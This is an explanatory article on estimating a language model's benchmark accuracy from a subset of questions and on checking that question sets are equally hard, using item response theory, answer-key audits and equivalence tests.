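# Estimating a language model's benchmark accuracy from a few questions, and checking that the questions are equally hard

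## What a benchmark score estimates and why question difficulty matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and to compare models. It may contain multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry, mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, or long assignments in which the model operates a computer. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely reported benchmark, has 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*.

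This field takes much of its vocabulary from educational testing, where a single scored question is called an item. Most benchmarks award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's accuracy is then the average of these scores, which is the fraction of questions it answers correctly.

### The response matrix

Developers and newspapers usually quote the accuracy alone. Underneath it lies a response matrix, a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Here is an invented one, with four models and a benchmark of only six questions:

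| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Full-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Share of models correct | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% | |

The average along a row is a model's full-benchmark score. The average down a column is the simplest measure of a question's difficulty, and item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, refines it. By the simple measure, Q1 is easy because every model got it right, and Q6 is hard because none did. A question's measured difficulty depends on which models are tested. If we count only Models A and B, Q5 is as easy as Q1, because both models got both questions right.

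Every benchmark run produces a row of such a table, but evaluators routinely discard the row once they have computed the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues against this practice and introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. The archive covers only about one in seven of the possible model-question pairs, and the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Anyone who wants to know how hard a benchmark's questions are therefore has to check first how many models answered each one.

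### Why evaluators run fewer questions

The main reason to estimate a benchmark score from a few questions is the cost of running the full benchmark. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, put the cost of running Humanity's Last Exam with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about $2,200, or about 88 cents a question. This was the highest figure it had given for any model.

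Agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, cost more per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. A single run of one of them, GAIA, cost up to $2,829. With eight attempts at each task instead of one, the total would have been roughly $320,000. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, also uses one run per model. It follows the older OSWorld, which it says used single runs partly because of costs of up to thousands of dollars per model.

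Developers pay such bills repeatedly because they test a model many times while training it. Time can also be short. Some safety testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Some benchmarks cost so little to run that an evaluator should use every question instead of estimating the score from a few. For example, running all 3,266 questions about wine in *OenoBench* (2026) cost one cent on the small model Llama 3.1 8B and $10.54 on DeepSeek R1.

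Research on reducing the number of questions in expensive benchmarks is called benchmark compression. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on it, most of them from 2024 or later, and cites evidence from several widely used benchmarks that fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those of the full set.

### Two things a score can estimate

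Suppose Model C has answered all six questions in the table. Its 50% is its exact accuracy on those six questions, so there is nothing left to estimate. But that score is only an estimate of how well Model C handles questions of this kind, because it depends on which questions were written. If the question writer had replaced Q4 with another problem that Model C failed, its score would have been 33%, with no change in the model.

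A benchmark score can estimate a model's result on exactly the questions in the benchmark, or its expected result on all questions of that kind. The two research traditions in this area differ in which of these they estimate. Ling and colleagues target the result on the benchmark itself, since they define compression as a partial evaluation that uses fewer resources and stays within a small tolerance of the full evaluation's result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and estimates the average score over that population.

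Sampling error is the part of a score's error that comes from which questions the evaluator happened to run. Evaluators usually measure it with the standard error. If many evaluators each tested the same model on their own random set of questions, their scores would scatter around the true value, and the standard error is the typical size of that scatter. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the score. About 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value.

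Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in the $2,200 run. The table below gives approximate standard errors for a model with that accuracy, tested on random subsets of different sizes. It assumes that each answer is scored right or wrong and that every question costs the same.

| Questions run | Cost | Standard error, in points, for the score on these 2,500 questions | Standard error, in points, for the score on all questions of this kind |
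|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $88 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 500 | $440 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,250 | $1,100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | $2,200 | 0 | 1.0 |

With 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 63% whether the evaluator is estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on questions of this kind in general. The two sampling errors diverge as the subset grows. After a full run, the error for the benchmark's own questions is zero, because none are left out of the average. For questions of this kind in general, an error of one point remains, so the interval is about 51% to 55%. No method of choosing or weighting the benchmark's questions can remove this remaining error, which shrinks only with more questions.

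An evaluator who wants to check a developer's published figure or place a new model on an existing leaderboard needs the model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Deciding whether a model is good enough at some type of work requires an estimate of its accuracy on that type of question in general, so the evaluator should report a standard error even after running the whole benchmark.

Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a second full run can produce a slightly different score. This source of error is separate from the choice of questions, and evaluators reduce it by repeating the run. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 40 hard physics questions from the benchmark CritPt v2 five times per model and averages all the attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Averaging reduces the random variation in a model's score on those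 40 questions, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only 40 questions.

The other caution is that the population of unseen questions is hypothetical, as Miller says. More than 1,000 contributors wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and nobody drew them at random from a larger set. The one-point standard error is therefore best read as the uncertainty about accuracy on other questions that the same process would have produced. It does not show whether such questions measure expert knowledge, expert reasoning, or something else.

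### How an easier subset raises a score

Suppose the evaluator can ask each model only three of the six questions. Model C happens to get Q1, Q2 and Q3 and scores 67%, while Model B gets Q4, Q5 and Q6 and scores 33%. On the full benchmark, Model B scores 67% and Model C scores 50%. Even Model D, the weakest of the four, would score 67% on the first three questions, the same as Model A's score on the last three.

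Real subsets are larger and less lopsided, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Let each column of the table stand for 100 questions, so that the benchmark has 600: 300 easy ones (the kinds in Q1 to Q3) and 300 hard ones (Q4 to Q6). Model B answers all of the easy questions and a third of the hard ones, for a full-benchmark score of 67%. Now run 100 questions:

- With 50 easy and 50 hard questions, Model B can expect 67%.
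- With 55 easy and 45 hard, it can expect 70%.
- With 60 easy and 40 hard, it can expect 73%.

A random draw of 100 contains 55 or more easy questions about one time in six. A draw with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones would be rare, but someone who picks questions by hand, or keeps only the short ones to save compute, could produce that mix without noticing. Gains of this size matter in practice. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the model beat the previous best score on Humanity's Last Exam by 3.6 points.

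Published scores also change when a benchmark's makers deliberately revise the questions. In the invented benchmark, every model gets Q1 right, so the makers might remove it because it doesn't help distinguish between the models. The four scores would then drop from 83%, 67%, 50% and 33% to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, even though no model had become worse and their order was the same.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, underwent a similar change on a larger scale. At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the index at its maximum effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed saturated questions (those that nearly all models now answer correctly) from one benchmark, added the 40 hard physics questions, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. The same model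 at the same setting scores 49 on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The revision also introduced new kinds of task and new weights, so we can't attribute the whole 17-point drop to harder questions. Still, the drop shows that an index score means little without knowing which questions produced it.

### Three meanings of matched difficulty

People who ask for questions "consistent in difficulty" may mean any of three things, and a set of questions can meet one of these requirements without meeting another.

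Evaluators may want a uniform set, meaning one whose questions are about equally hard. Q4 and Q5 form a uniform set, since half of the models answered each correctly. Uniformity matters when questions must be interchangeable. A test with graded levels needs it within each level. An evaluator who checks a deployed model with a few new questions every day also needs it, so that the score doesn't change just because one day's questions were harder. A uniform set is usually a poor guide to the full-benchmark score. On Q4 and Q5, Model A scores 100% and Model D scores 0%, but on all six questions they score 83% and 33%.

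Or they may want parallel sets, meaning two sets of different questions with the same spread of difficulty. An evaluator needs these when two models, or one model on two dates, will answer different questions. Evaluators usually do this to keep some questions private, because a model may have seen published ones in training. Artificial Analysis, for instance, tests models on 657 private tasks held out from AutomationBench, a benchmark of office software work. A score on those tasks is comparable with a score on the public tasks only if the two sets are equally hard.

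Checking that two sets of questions have the same average difficulty is not enough. If one set contains Q1, Q2 and Q6 and another contains Q3, Q4 and Q5, the average share of correct answers is 58% in both. But Models A, B and C all score 67% on the first set, and 100%, 67% and 33% on the second. Their scores differ only on the second set because its questions are of medium difficulty, while those in the first are all very easy or very hard.

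The remaining possibility is a representative subset, which has the same spread of difficulty as the full benchmark. An evaluator needs one to compare a subset's plain average with other models' full-benchmark scores, unless they know how the subset differs from the full benchmark and correct for the difference with weights or a prediction model. Without a correction, an unrepresentative subset biases the score, as it did for Model B above.

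When every model answers the same questions and the evaluator only wants to know which model did better on them, neither parallel sets nor a representative subset is needed. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) runs each of six small models on one fixed subset of each benchmark and compares them question by question, so no model gets easier questions than another. The choice of subset still affects how much the comparison reveals. For example, a subset of Q1, Q2 and Q6 would be fair to Models A, B and C but would leave them tied.

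Two small sets of questions can be equally difficult and still give a particular model very different scores. Q2 and Q4 are as difficult as Q3 and Q5, since in each pair three of the four models answered one question correctly and two answered the other correctly. Yet Model C scores 100% on Q2 and Q4 and 0% on Q3 and Q5. Difficulty is an average over a group of models, and each model differs from that average in its own way, depending on which facts it has learned. With only two questions, these differences can outweigh everything else that affects the score. They tend to cancel out only as the number of questions grows.

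## Measuring how hard each question is

To match questions on difficulty, an evaluator needs a difficulty value for each one. Some benchmarks include these values. Other ways of getting them require thousands of model answers, and two methods can give very different values for the same question.

### Makers' labels and human results

MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems, sorts them into five difficulty levels. In GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, two experts rated the difficulty of each question on a four-point scale. Evaluators need only the benchmark's own files to use these labels, but the labels are coarse, since five levels cannot rank thousands of problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also mostly reflect how hard people find the questions. Different questions may be hard for current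 models.

Human solve rates (the share of people who answer correctly) and solve times replace an expert's impression of difficulty with a measurement. Exam boards already have this data, but for a new benchmark of expert-level questions, someone would have to recruit and pay many experts. A solve rate also depends on who took the test. A 40% rate among olympiad contestants indicates a much harder question than 40% among all school leavers. Solve times rise with the length of the text as well as the difficulty of the problem, and they can be long for problems that a machine solves quickly. For example, multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes a person minutes, but a model with a code tool needs only one line of code.

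Questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for language models too. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers estimated question difficulty from the answers of a varied group of language models. Their estimates correlated highly with values from human test takers. Human results are therefore a reasonable first guess at difficulty for models when no model has yet answered the questions.

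### The failure rate across reference models

If someone has published a response matrix, an evaluator can use it to calculate each question's failure rate, the share of reference models (models that have already answered the benchmark's questions) that got it wrong. This rate is imprecise when there are few models. If half of 12 models fail a question, the failure rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 22% to 78%. In the OpenEval archive, the standard error for a question that half the models fail ranges from 15 points in the dataset with the fewest models to 3 points in the one with the most.

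These figures assume that the models are independent, but many public models are variants of one another. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, analyzed results from 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. On the questions about government and politics, models derived from the Mistral family formed a separate band, which suggests that they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Including twenty such variants in a reference group would count one family's gaps in knowledge twenty times when estimating difficulty. To limit this problem, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models for an audit, avoiding any pair whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

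Failure rates also mislead when different models answered different questions, which is the problem that item response theory was built to solve.

### The target model's own success rate

An evaluator who cares about only one model can ask it each question many times and record how often it succeeds. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) did this with four open models in *Beyond the Singular*, collecting 50 answers per question on four benchmarks. They argue that a difficulty estimate pooled over many models can be wrong for the target model, because a question easy for one model may be hard for another.

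The method's drawback is that it needs many answers to each question. Fifty answers to each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of instruction following, come to 27,050 answers, 50 times as many as in the single full run the evaluator was trying to avoid. Fewer repeats give a poor estimate. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 answers and 22 with five. The method makes more sense for someone who will test the same deployed model every day and wants interchangeable questions.

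Using the same answers to select questions and to score the model biases the score. Suppose an evaluator labels a question "easy" if the model answers it correctly five times out of five. A question with a true success rate of 80% passes that filter about a third of the time, so the chosen questions look easier than they are, and measuring the model's real accuracy on them requires fresh answers. The difficulty values are also specific to one model, and a new version may need new ones.

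### Item response theory

Suppose ten weak models answer one question and ten strong models answer another, and five models in each group succeed. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%, although the one that half of the strong models failed is clearly harder. Item response theory (IRT) corrects for who answered by giving each model an ability and each question a difficulty, on the same scale. Its simplest form is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

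P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

We can compare the two groups of models if they answer some of the same questions. Suppose all twenty models also answered 100 questions of difficulty 0, on which the weak models averaged 27% and the strong ones 88%. According to the table, the weak models have an ability of −1 and the strong models an ability of 2. A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, so the weak models' question has a difficulty of −1 and the strong models' question a difficulty of 2.

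IRT can now estimate how each model would have done on the question it wasn't given. A strong model would have a 95% chance of answering the weak models' question correctly, while a weak model would have a 5% chance on the strong models' question. If all twenty models had answered both, the expected failure rates would have been 27% on the weak models' question and 73% on the strong models' question. Without shared questions, or some models that answered both questions, we could not tell from the data which was harder.

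Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known at the start. Takayama and Shimizu's procedure holds the difficulties fixed while it finds the abilities that best explain the answers, then holds the abilities fixed while it finds the best difficulties, and repeats until the values settle. Given the abilities, a question's difficulty is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For example, if models with abilities of −1, 1 and 2 each answer a question ten times and get 15 of the 30 answers right, its difficulty is 0.73, because at that value we would expect about 1.5, 5.7 and 7.8 correct answers, which total 15. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no probability, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. Difficulties from two separate analyses can be compared only after using shared questions or models to put them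 on the same scale.

When every model has answered every question equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the questions in exactly the same order as their failure rates do, because it uses only each question's total of correct answers. It changes only the spacing between them. Among equally able models, a rise in failure rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to a question's difficulty, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to failure rates because they think difficulty should depend on how capable the models that failed were, but with equal numbers of answers, the one-parameter ranking doesn't depend on which models failed. IRT is most useful for tables with many missing answers, such as OpenEval's.

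### Discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter model assumes that every question separates strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination value as well, and the three-parameter model adds the chance of guessing correctly. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fit all three forms. In words, the two longer ones are:

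P(correct) = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

P(correct) = guessing + (1 − guessing) × σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 62% chance of answering correctly if the question's discrimination is 0.5, and an 88% chance if it is 2. On a four-option question with a guessing value of 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

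Discrimination changes what ability means, because a correct answer to a sharply discriminating question counts for more. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different abilities. Discrimination can also make difficulty meaningless. In Takayama and Shimizu's calculation, difficulty is a ratio with discrimination in the denominator, so it becomes very unstable when discrimination is close to zero. Of the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero. Strong models did no better on these questions than weak ones, so there is no level of ability at which models begin to succeed.

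The one-parameter model, with a fixed guessing value for multiple-choice questions, is the safer choice for most evaluators. Sun and colleagues compared it with the two-parameter model on 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The one-parameter model scored better on 21, and on the other four the two-parameter calculations were too unreliable to use. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that extra parameters did not improve predictions even with 172 models and 22 datasets.

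Dhar and colleagues found that the longer formulas usually fit the answers within a language better. They then measured how closely rankings of the same 250 mathematics problems agreed across 11 language versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.54 for difficulty under the one-parameter formula and only about 0.19 for discrimination under the two-parameter formula. Even 0.54 is moderate, so an evaluator should measure difficulty again after translating a benchmark.

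### What an IRT probability means for one model

In IRT, a 50% chance of a correct answer can mean that every model succeeds in half of its attempts, or that half of the models always succeed and the rest always fail. For example, ten models of equal ability might each get a tricky calculation right half the time, while only five of them know an obscure fact. If each model answers both questions once, about five get each question right, so IRT assigns both questions the same difficulty.

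An IRT probability therefore mixes the randomness in a model's answers with how well that model suits that question. A model can have different success rates on two questions of equal IRT difficulty, which is why Model C in the invented table could score so differently on two equally difficult pairs.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can separate the two causes. Zhang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a given model's success rate on most questions was near 0% or 100%. On three benchmarks that demand more reasoning or careful instruction following, many success rates fell in between.

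Another check is how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one on the same question. Sun and colleagues found this in 25% of comparisons on GPQA Diamond, the hard subset of GPQA, but in only 5% on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. Some of these reversals come from chance, because each model answered each question only four times. Even so, a question's difficulty value is a much better guide to whether a particular model will get it right on ZebraLogic than on GPQA Diamond.

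### How many reference models are enough

Under the one-parameter model, if each reference model answers the question once and we already know the models' abilities, the standard error of the question's difficulty is at least 2 divided by the square root of the number of reference models. The last column below shows the resulting uncertainty about a target model whose ability equals the question's estimated difficulty.

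| Reference models | Smallest standard error of difficulty | 95% range for the target model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 47% to 53% |

Halving the error takes four times as many models. Takayama and Shimizu saw the same pattern in simulations of the two-parameter model with up to 1,000 models.

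Sun and colleagues used only 12 models for most of their benchmarks. They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model answered every question up to 32 times on small mathematics contests and four times on most other benchmarks. For the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, this came to 9,504 answers. For agent tasks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models, with one attempt per task.

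The researchers ran four checks on each response matrix before fitting the IRT model. Two measure how well the results distinguish between models and between questions. Each is the average of 4p(1 − p) over all models or all questions, where p is a model's accuracy or a question's share of correct answers. The average is 1 if every p is 50% and 0 if every p is 0% or 100%, and the researchers required at least 0.3. The other two checks measure how often a stronger model does worse than a weaker one, and how often a model does worse on an easier question than on a harder one. They required both rates to be 30% or lower. After fitting, they ran three more checks to test whether the computation had converged. All 25 benchmarks passed all seven checks.

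A response matrix can pass the first four checks even if it has too few models. The invented table from the previous section has four models that each answered once, and it passes easily, with information values of 0.83 and 0.58 and reversal rates of 6% and 2%. The checks catch uninformative or inconsistent matrices, but even a tiny matrix can be informative and consistent.

Sun and colleagues also removed one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The new values had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This suggests that no single model had much influence on the estimates. But the two sets of models in each comparison share 11 models, so the test cannot show how the difficulties would change with a different dozen. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which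 two separate random groups of 500 open models produced MMLU difficulties with a correlation of 0.992. That result may not hold for the newest commercial models.

Repeated answers cannot fully make up for having few models. If failures were pure chance, 32 answers from each model would cut the error in the table more than fivefold, but if each model either knew the answer or didn't, the repeats would add nothing. Sun and colleagues treat every repeat as a separate trial with the same probability, so their fit probably understates the uncertainty on questions that depend on what a particular model knows.

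Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation methods on simulated data, where the true values are known. They took realistic question properties and model abilities from six benchmarks and generated answers under three common IRT models, covering 18,000 conditions in all. The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable question values and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 models were too few to recover question properties well.

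The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues showed that their estimates were stable, while Jiang and colleagues tested whether estimates were correct. Sun and colleagues also used their estimates mainly to describe the spread of difficulty across whole benchmarks, where errors on single questions partly average out. An evaluator with about a dozen models can sort questions into easy, medium and hard, but needs at least a hundred reasonably independent models to claim that two particular questions are equally difficult.

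Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any evaluator can run, and *Model or Scaffold?* applies it:

1. Fit the IRT model to the real response matrix and treat the resulting abilities and difficulties as if they were true.
2. Use them to generate many artificial response matrices with the same number of models and questions.
3. Fit the IRT model to each artificial matrix.
4. Compare the recovered difficulties with the values used to generate the data.

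If the recovered values are too far off for the intended use, the evaluator needs more models. The check assumes that the IRT formula is right, so it measures only the error from limited data.

The reference models should also be close in ability to the target model, because questions that differ greatly in difficulty for weak models can be almost equally hard for a strong one. Under the one-parameter formula, a model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 1. For a model with an ability of 3, the chances are 98% and 88%. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks with 12 models and found that the highest question difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the top models had abilities well above 3.

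IRT cannot determine a question's difficulty from the answers alone if every reference model fails it or every one solves it. When they all fail, a higher difficulty always fits the answers better, so the best-fitting value is infinite. Software usually avoids this by assuming in advance that most difficulties lie near zero, but the reported difficulty then depends on that assumption as much as on the data. An evaluator should group such questions as "failed by all" or "solved by all" rather than rank them.

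### Predicting difficulty from the question's text

All the measures based on model results require models to have answered the question. Truong and colleagues tried to remove that requirement by training a predictor on 217,268 questions. It converts a question's text into a list of numbers and learns how those numbers relate to IRT difficulty, so for a new question it needs only the text. They report that predicted difficulties perform similarly to difficulties estimated from answers, at a much lower cost.

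Difficulties estimated from answers are also imperfect. Truong and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them with the one-parameter model. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a text predictor that matches such difficulties therefore leaves much uncertainty about a single question.

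When Zhou and colleagues added text information to their IRT method, its accuracy in predicting answers fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They suggest that similarly worded questions may not behave alike. For instance, "What is the 10th prime number?" is much easier than "What is the 10,000th prime number?" But their test used questions that models had already answered, where text adds little, so text might still help with predictions for new questions.

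Much of the other research predicts difficulty for students. Ormerod (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, trained language models to imitate students of varying ability and calculated each question's difficulty from the simulated answers. This was much more accurate than standard regression methods. Anyone evaluating AI models would still need to check such predictions against real model results, for the same reason that human solve rates need checking.

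Running models on a new question is often a better way to measure its difficulty than predicting it from the text, and still takes little compute. Sun and colleagues did this with their reference models, keeping the models' abilities fixed. With 12 models and four answers each, that takes 48 answers per question. Predicting difficulty from the text is more attractive when there are hundreds of thousands of new questions, or when the questions are too sensitive to send to a dozen outside models.

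### Wrong answer keys

Every model in the invented table failed Q6. If the answer key for Q6 is wrong and all four models gave the true answer, Q6 may be the easiest of the six questions. The same error distorts the target model's success rate and the question's IRT difficulty, and a text predictor trained on those values learns from incorrect data.

Land and Bikel searched for such errors among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. The usual IRT formulas have no way to express that strong models reliably reject an answer, so they record the question as very hard or poorly discriminating. Land and Bikel used a four-parameter formula, which adds a ceiling, the highest chance of success that any model can reach:

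P(correct) = guessing + (ceiling − guessing) × σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling set to 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the key, and once with it set to 0, so that a strong enough model never does. If the second fit explained the answers better, they flagged the question. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, not counting those with no clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key. Across all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made these verdicts by weighing the judgments of several strong models, so the figures measure agreement with AI models, not with human experts. Land and Bikel also assumed that every key in GPQA Diamond was correct, so the audit gives no error rate for that benchmark.

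Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key is much simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% among the top 200 questions. An evaluator with a response matrix can do this in a spreadsheet.

With only one model, the consistency of its answers can help identify mislabeled questions. A model tends to give varied wrong answers to a hard question, so if it keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, that answer may be right. Zhang and colleagues found 18 GSM8K questions on which Llama 3.1 70B rarely matched the answer key but mostly repeated the same answer. They checked the questions by hand and found that eight were mislabeled or ambiguous. The other ten were sound, and the model was consistently wrong on them, so a person has to review flagged questions before deleting them.

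Errors in the answer key matter most among the questions that look hardest. Zhang and colleagues put GSM8K's error rate at about 5%, or about 66 of its 1,319 questions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3%, which is equivalent to missing about 62 questions. The questions it missed may not be the flawed ones, but for a model this strong, errors in the answer key could account for much of the apparent difficulty.

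To measure a model's ability, the evaluator should correct or remove flawed questions before matching questions by difficulty. But if the goal is to reproduce a published full-benchmark score, the evaluator has to keep flawed questions in their original proportion, because the published score includes them.

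## Checking that sets of questions are equally hard

An evaluator who has two sets of questions, such as a public set and a private one, can check whether they are equally hard by running the same models on both. The check has five steps:

1. Decide how large a difference in average score is acceptable, before looking at any results.
2. Run the same reference models on both sets, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts.
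3. Compare the average scores on the two sets.
4. Compare the whole spread of difficulty.
5. Repeat the comparison of averages within each family of models.

The tolerated difference in difficulty depends on what the sets are for. If the evaluator wants to detect a 4-point improvement between two versions of a model, a 3-point difference in difficulty could hide most of it, so the tolerance should be 1 or 2 points. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose one slightly larger than the difference they found.

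A model trained on one of the sets makes a poor reference model, because it scores too high on that set and makes the set look easier than it is.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

An ordinary significance test assumes that the sets are equally hard and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few questions, the data rarely contradict it, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the sets match, though evaluators often treat it as proof.

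Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions from each of two sources and measures each question's success rate, the share of reference models that answer it correctly. If these rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each source, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.3 × √(2/100), or 4.2 percentage points. The observed difference must then exceed 8.3 points to be statistically significant. If one source is really 5 points harder, the observed difference will fall short of that threshold nearly four times out of five.

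An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the sources differ by more than the tolerance, and accepts a match only if the data rule that out. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the averages and declares a match if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One checks that the new source is not too easy, and the other checks that it is not too hard.

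With n questions from each source, the interval extends 1.645 × 0.3 × √(2/n) to each side of the observed difference. For a tolerance of 2 points and an observed difference of zero, it fits when n is about 1,220. But two equally hard sources rarely produce an observed difference of exactly zero, so an evaluator who wants a good chance of passing needs more questions:

| Tolerance, in points | Questions from each source if the observed difference is zero | Questions from each source for an 80% chance of passing if the sources are equally hard |
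|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,870 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 1,220 | 3,850 |
| 3 | 540 | 1,710 |
| 5 | 195 | 620 |

With large samples, the two tests can disagree in the opposite way. With 10,000 questions from each source and an observed difference of 1 point, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The difference is statistically significant, but the sources still match within 2 points.

### Two sources or two particular sets

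The numbers in the table apply to sources of questions, such as two teams of writers whose future questions the evaluator also plans to use. Many evaluators instead have two finished sets and will use only those questions. Once the reference models have answered all of them, the evaluator knows those models' average difference in accuracy between the two sets, apart from the randomness of individual runs. The main uncertainty is whether other models would show the same difference.

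Suppose 12 reference models score an average of 0.5 points higher on one set than on the other, and the differences for individual models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 90% interval for the average difference across models of this kind is −0.3 to 1.3, well within a tolerance of 2 points. But the 90% range for one new model is −2.3 to 3.3. With 100 reference models, it would still be about −2 to 3, because the difference between the two sets varies from model to model. Larger sets of questions would help more, because these variations tend to cancel out over many questions.

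The fifth step is needed because this calculation assumes that the reference models are independent and that the target model is another of the same kind. If one family of models scores 3 points lower on the new set and another scores 3 points higher, the average difference is zero, but the sets aren't equally hard for either family.

### Comparing the whole spread of difficulty

In the invented table from the first section, Q1, Q2 and Q6 have the same average difficulty as Q3, Q4 and Q5 but a different spread. The Wasserstein distance detects this kind of mismatch. To compute it for two sets of equal size, we sort each set by difficulty, pair the questions in order, and average the absolute differences within the pairs. The failure rates are 0, 0.25 and 1 in one set and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. The differences are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the distance is about 0.33.

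Two random sets of questions from the same source differ a little in difficulty. If difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two random sets of 100 questions have an average distance of about 0.04. An evaluator can find the distance to expect by chance for their own questions by pooling both sets, splitting the pool at random many times and calculating the distance each time.

Sun and colleagues proved a theorem that connects this distance to rankings. If the gap between two models' success rates changes by at most L per unit of question difficulty, then their score gaps on two sets differ by at most L times the distance between the sets. The proof uses the same kind of pairing. Within each pair, the gap changes by at most L times the difference in difficulty, and averaging over the pairs gives the result. For example, if L is 0.3 and the distance is 0.05, the score gaps differ by at most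 1.5 points, so a model that leads by more than 1.5 points on one set cannot trail on the other. The theorem compares a benchmark with any target distribution of difficulty, which can be that of a second question set.

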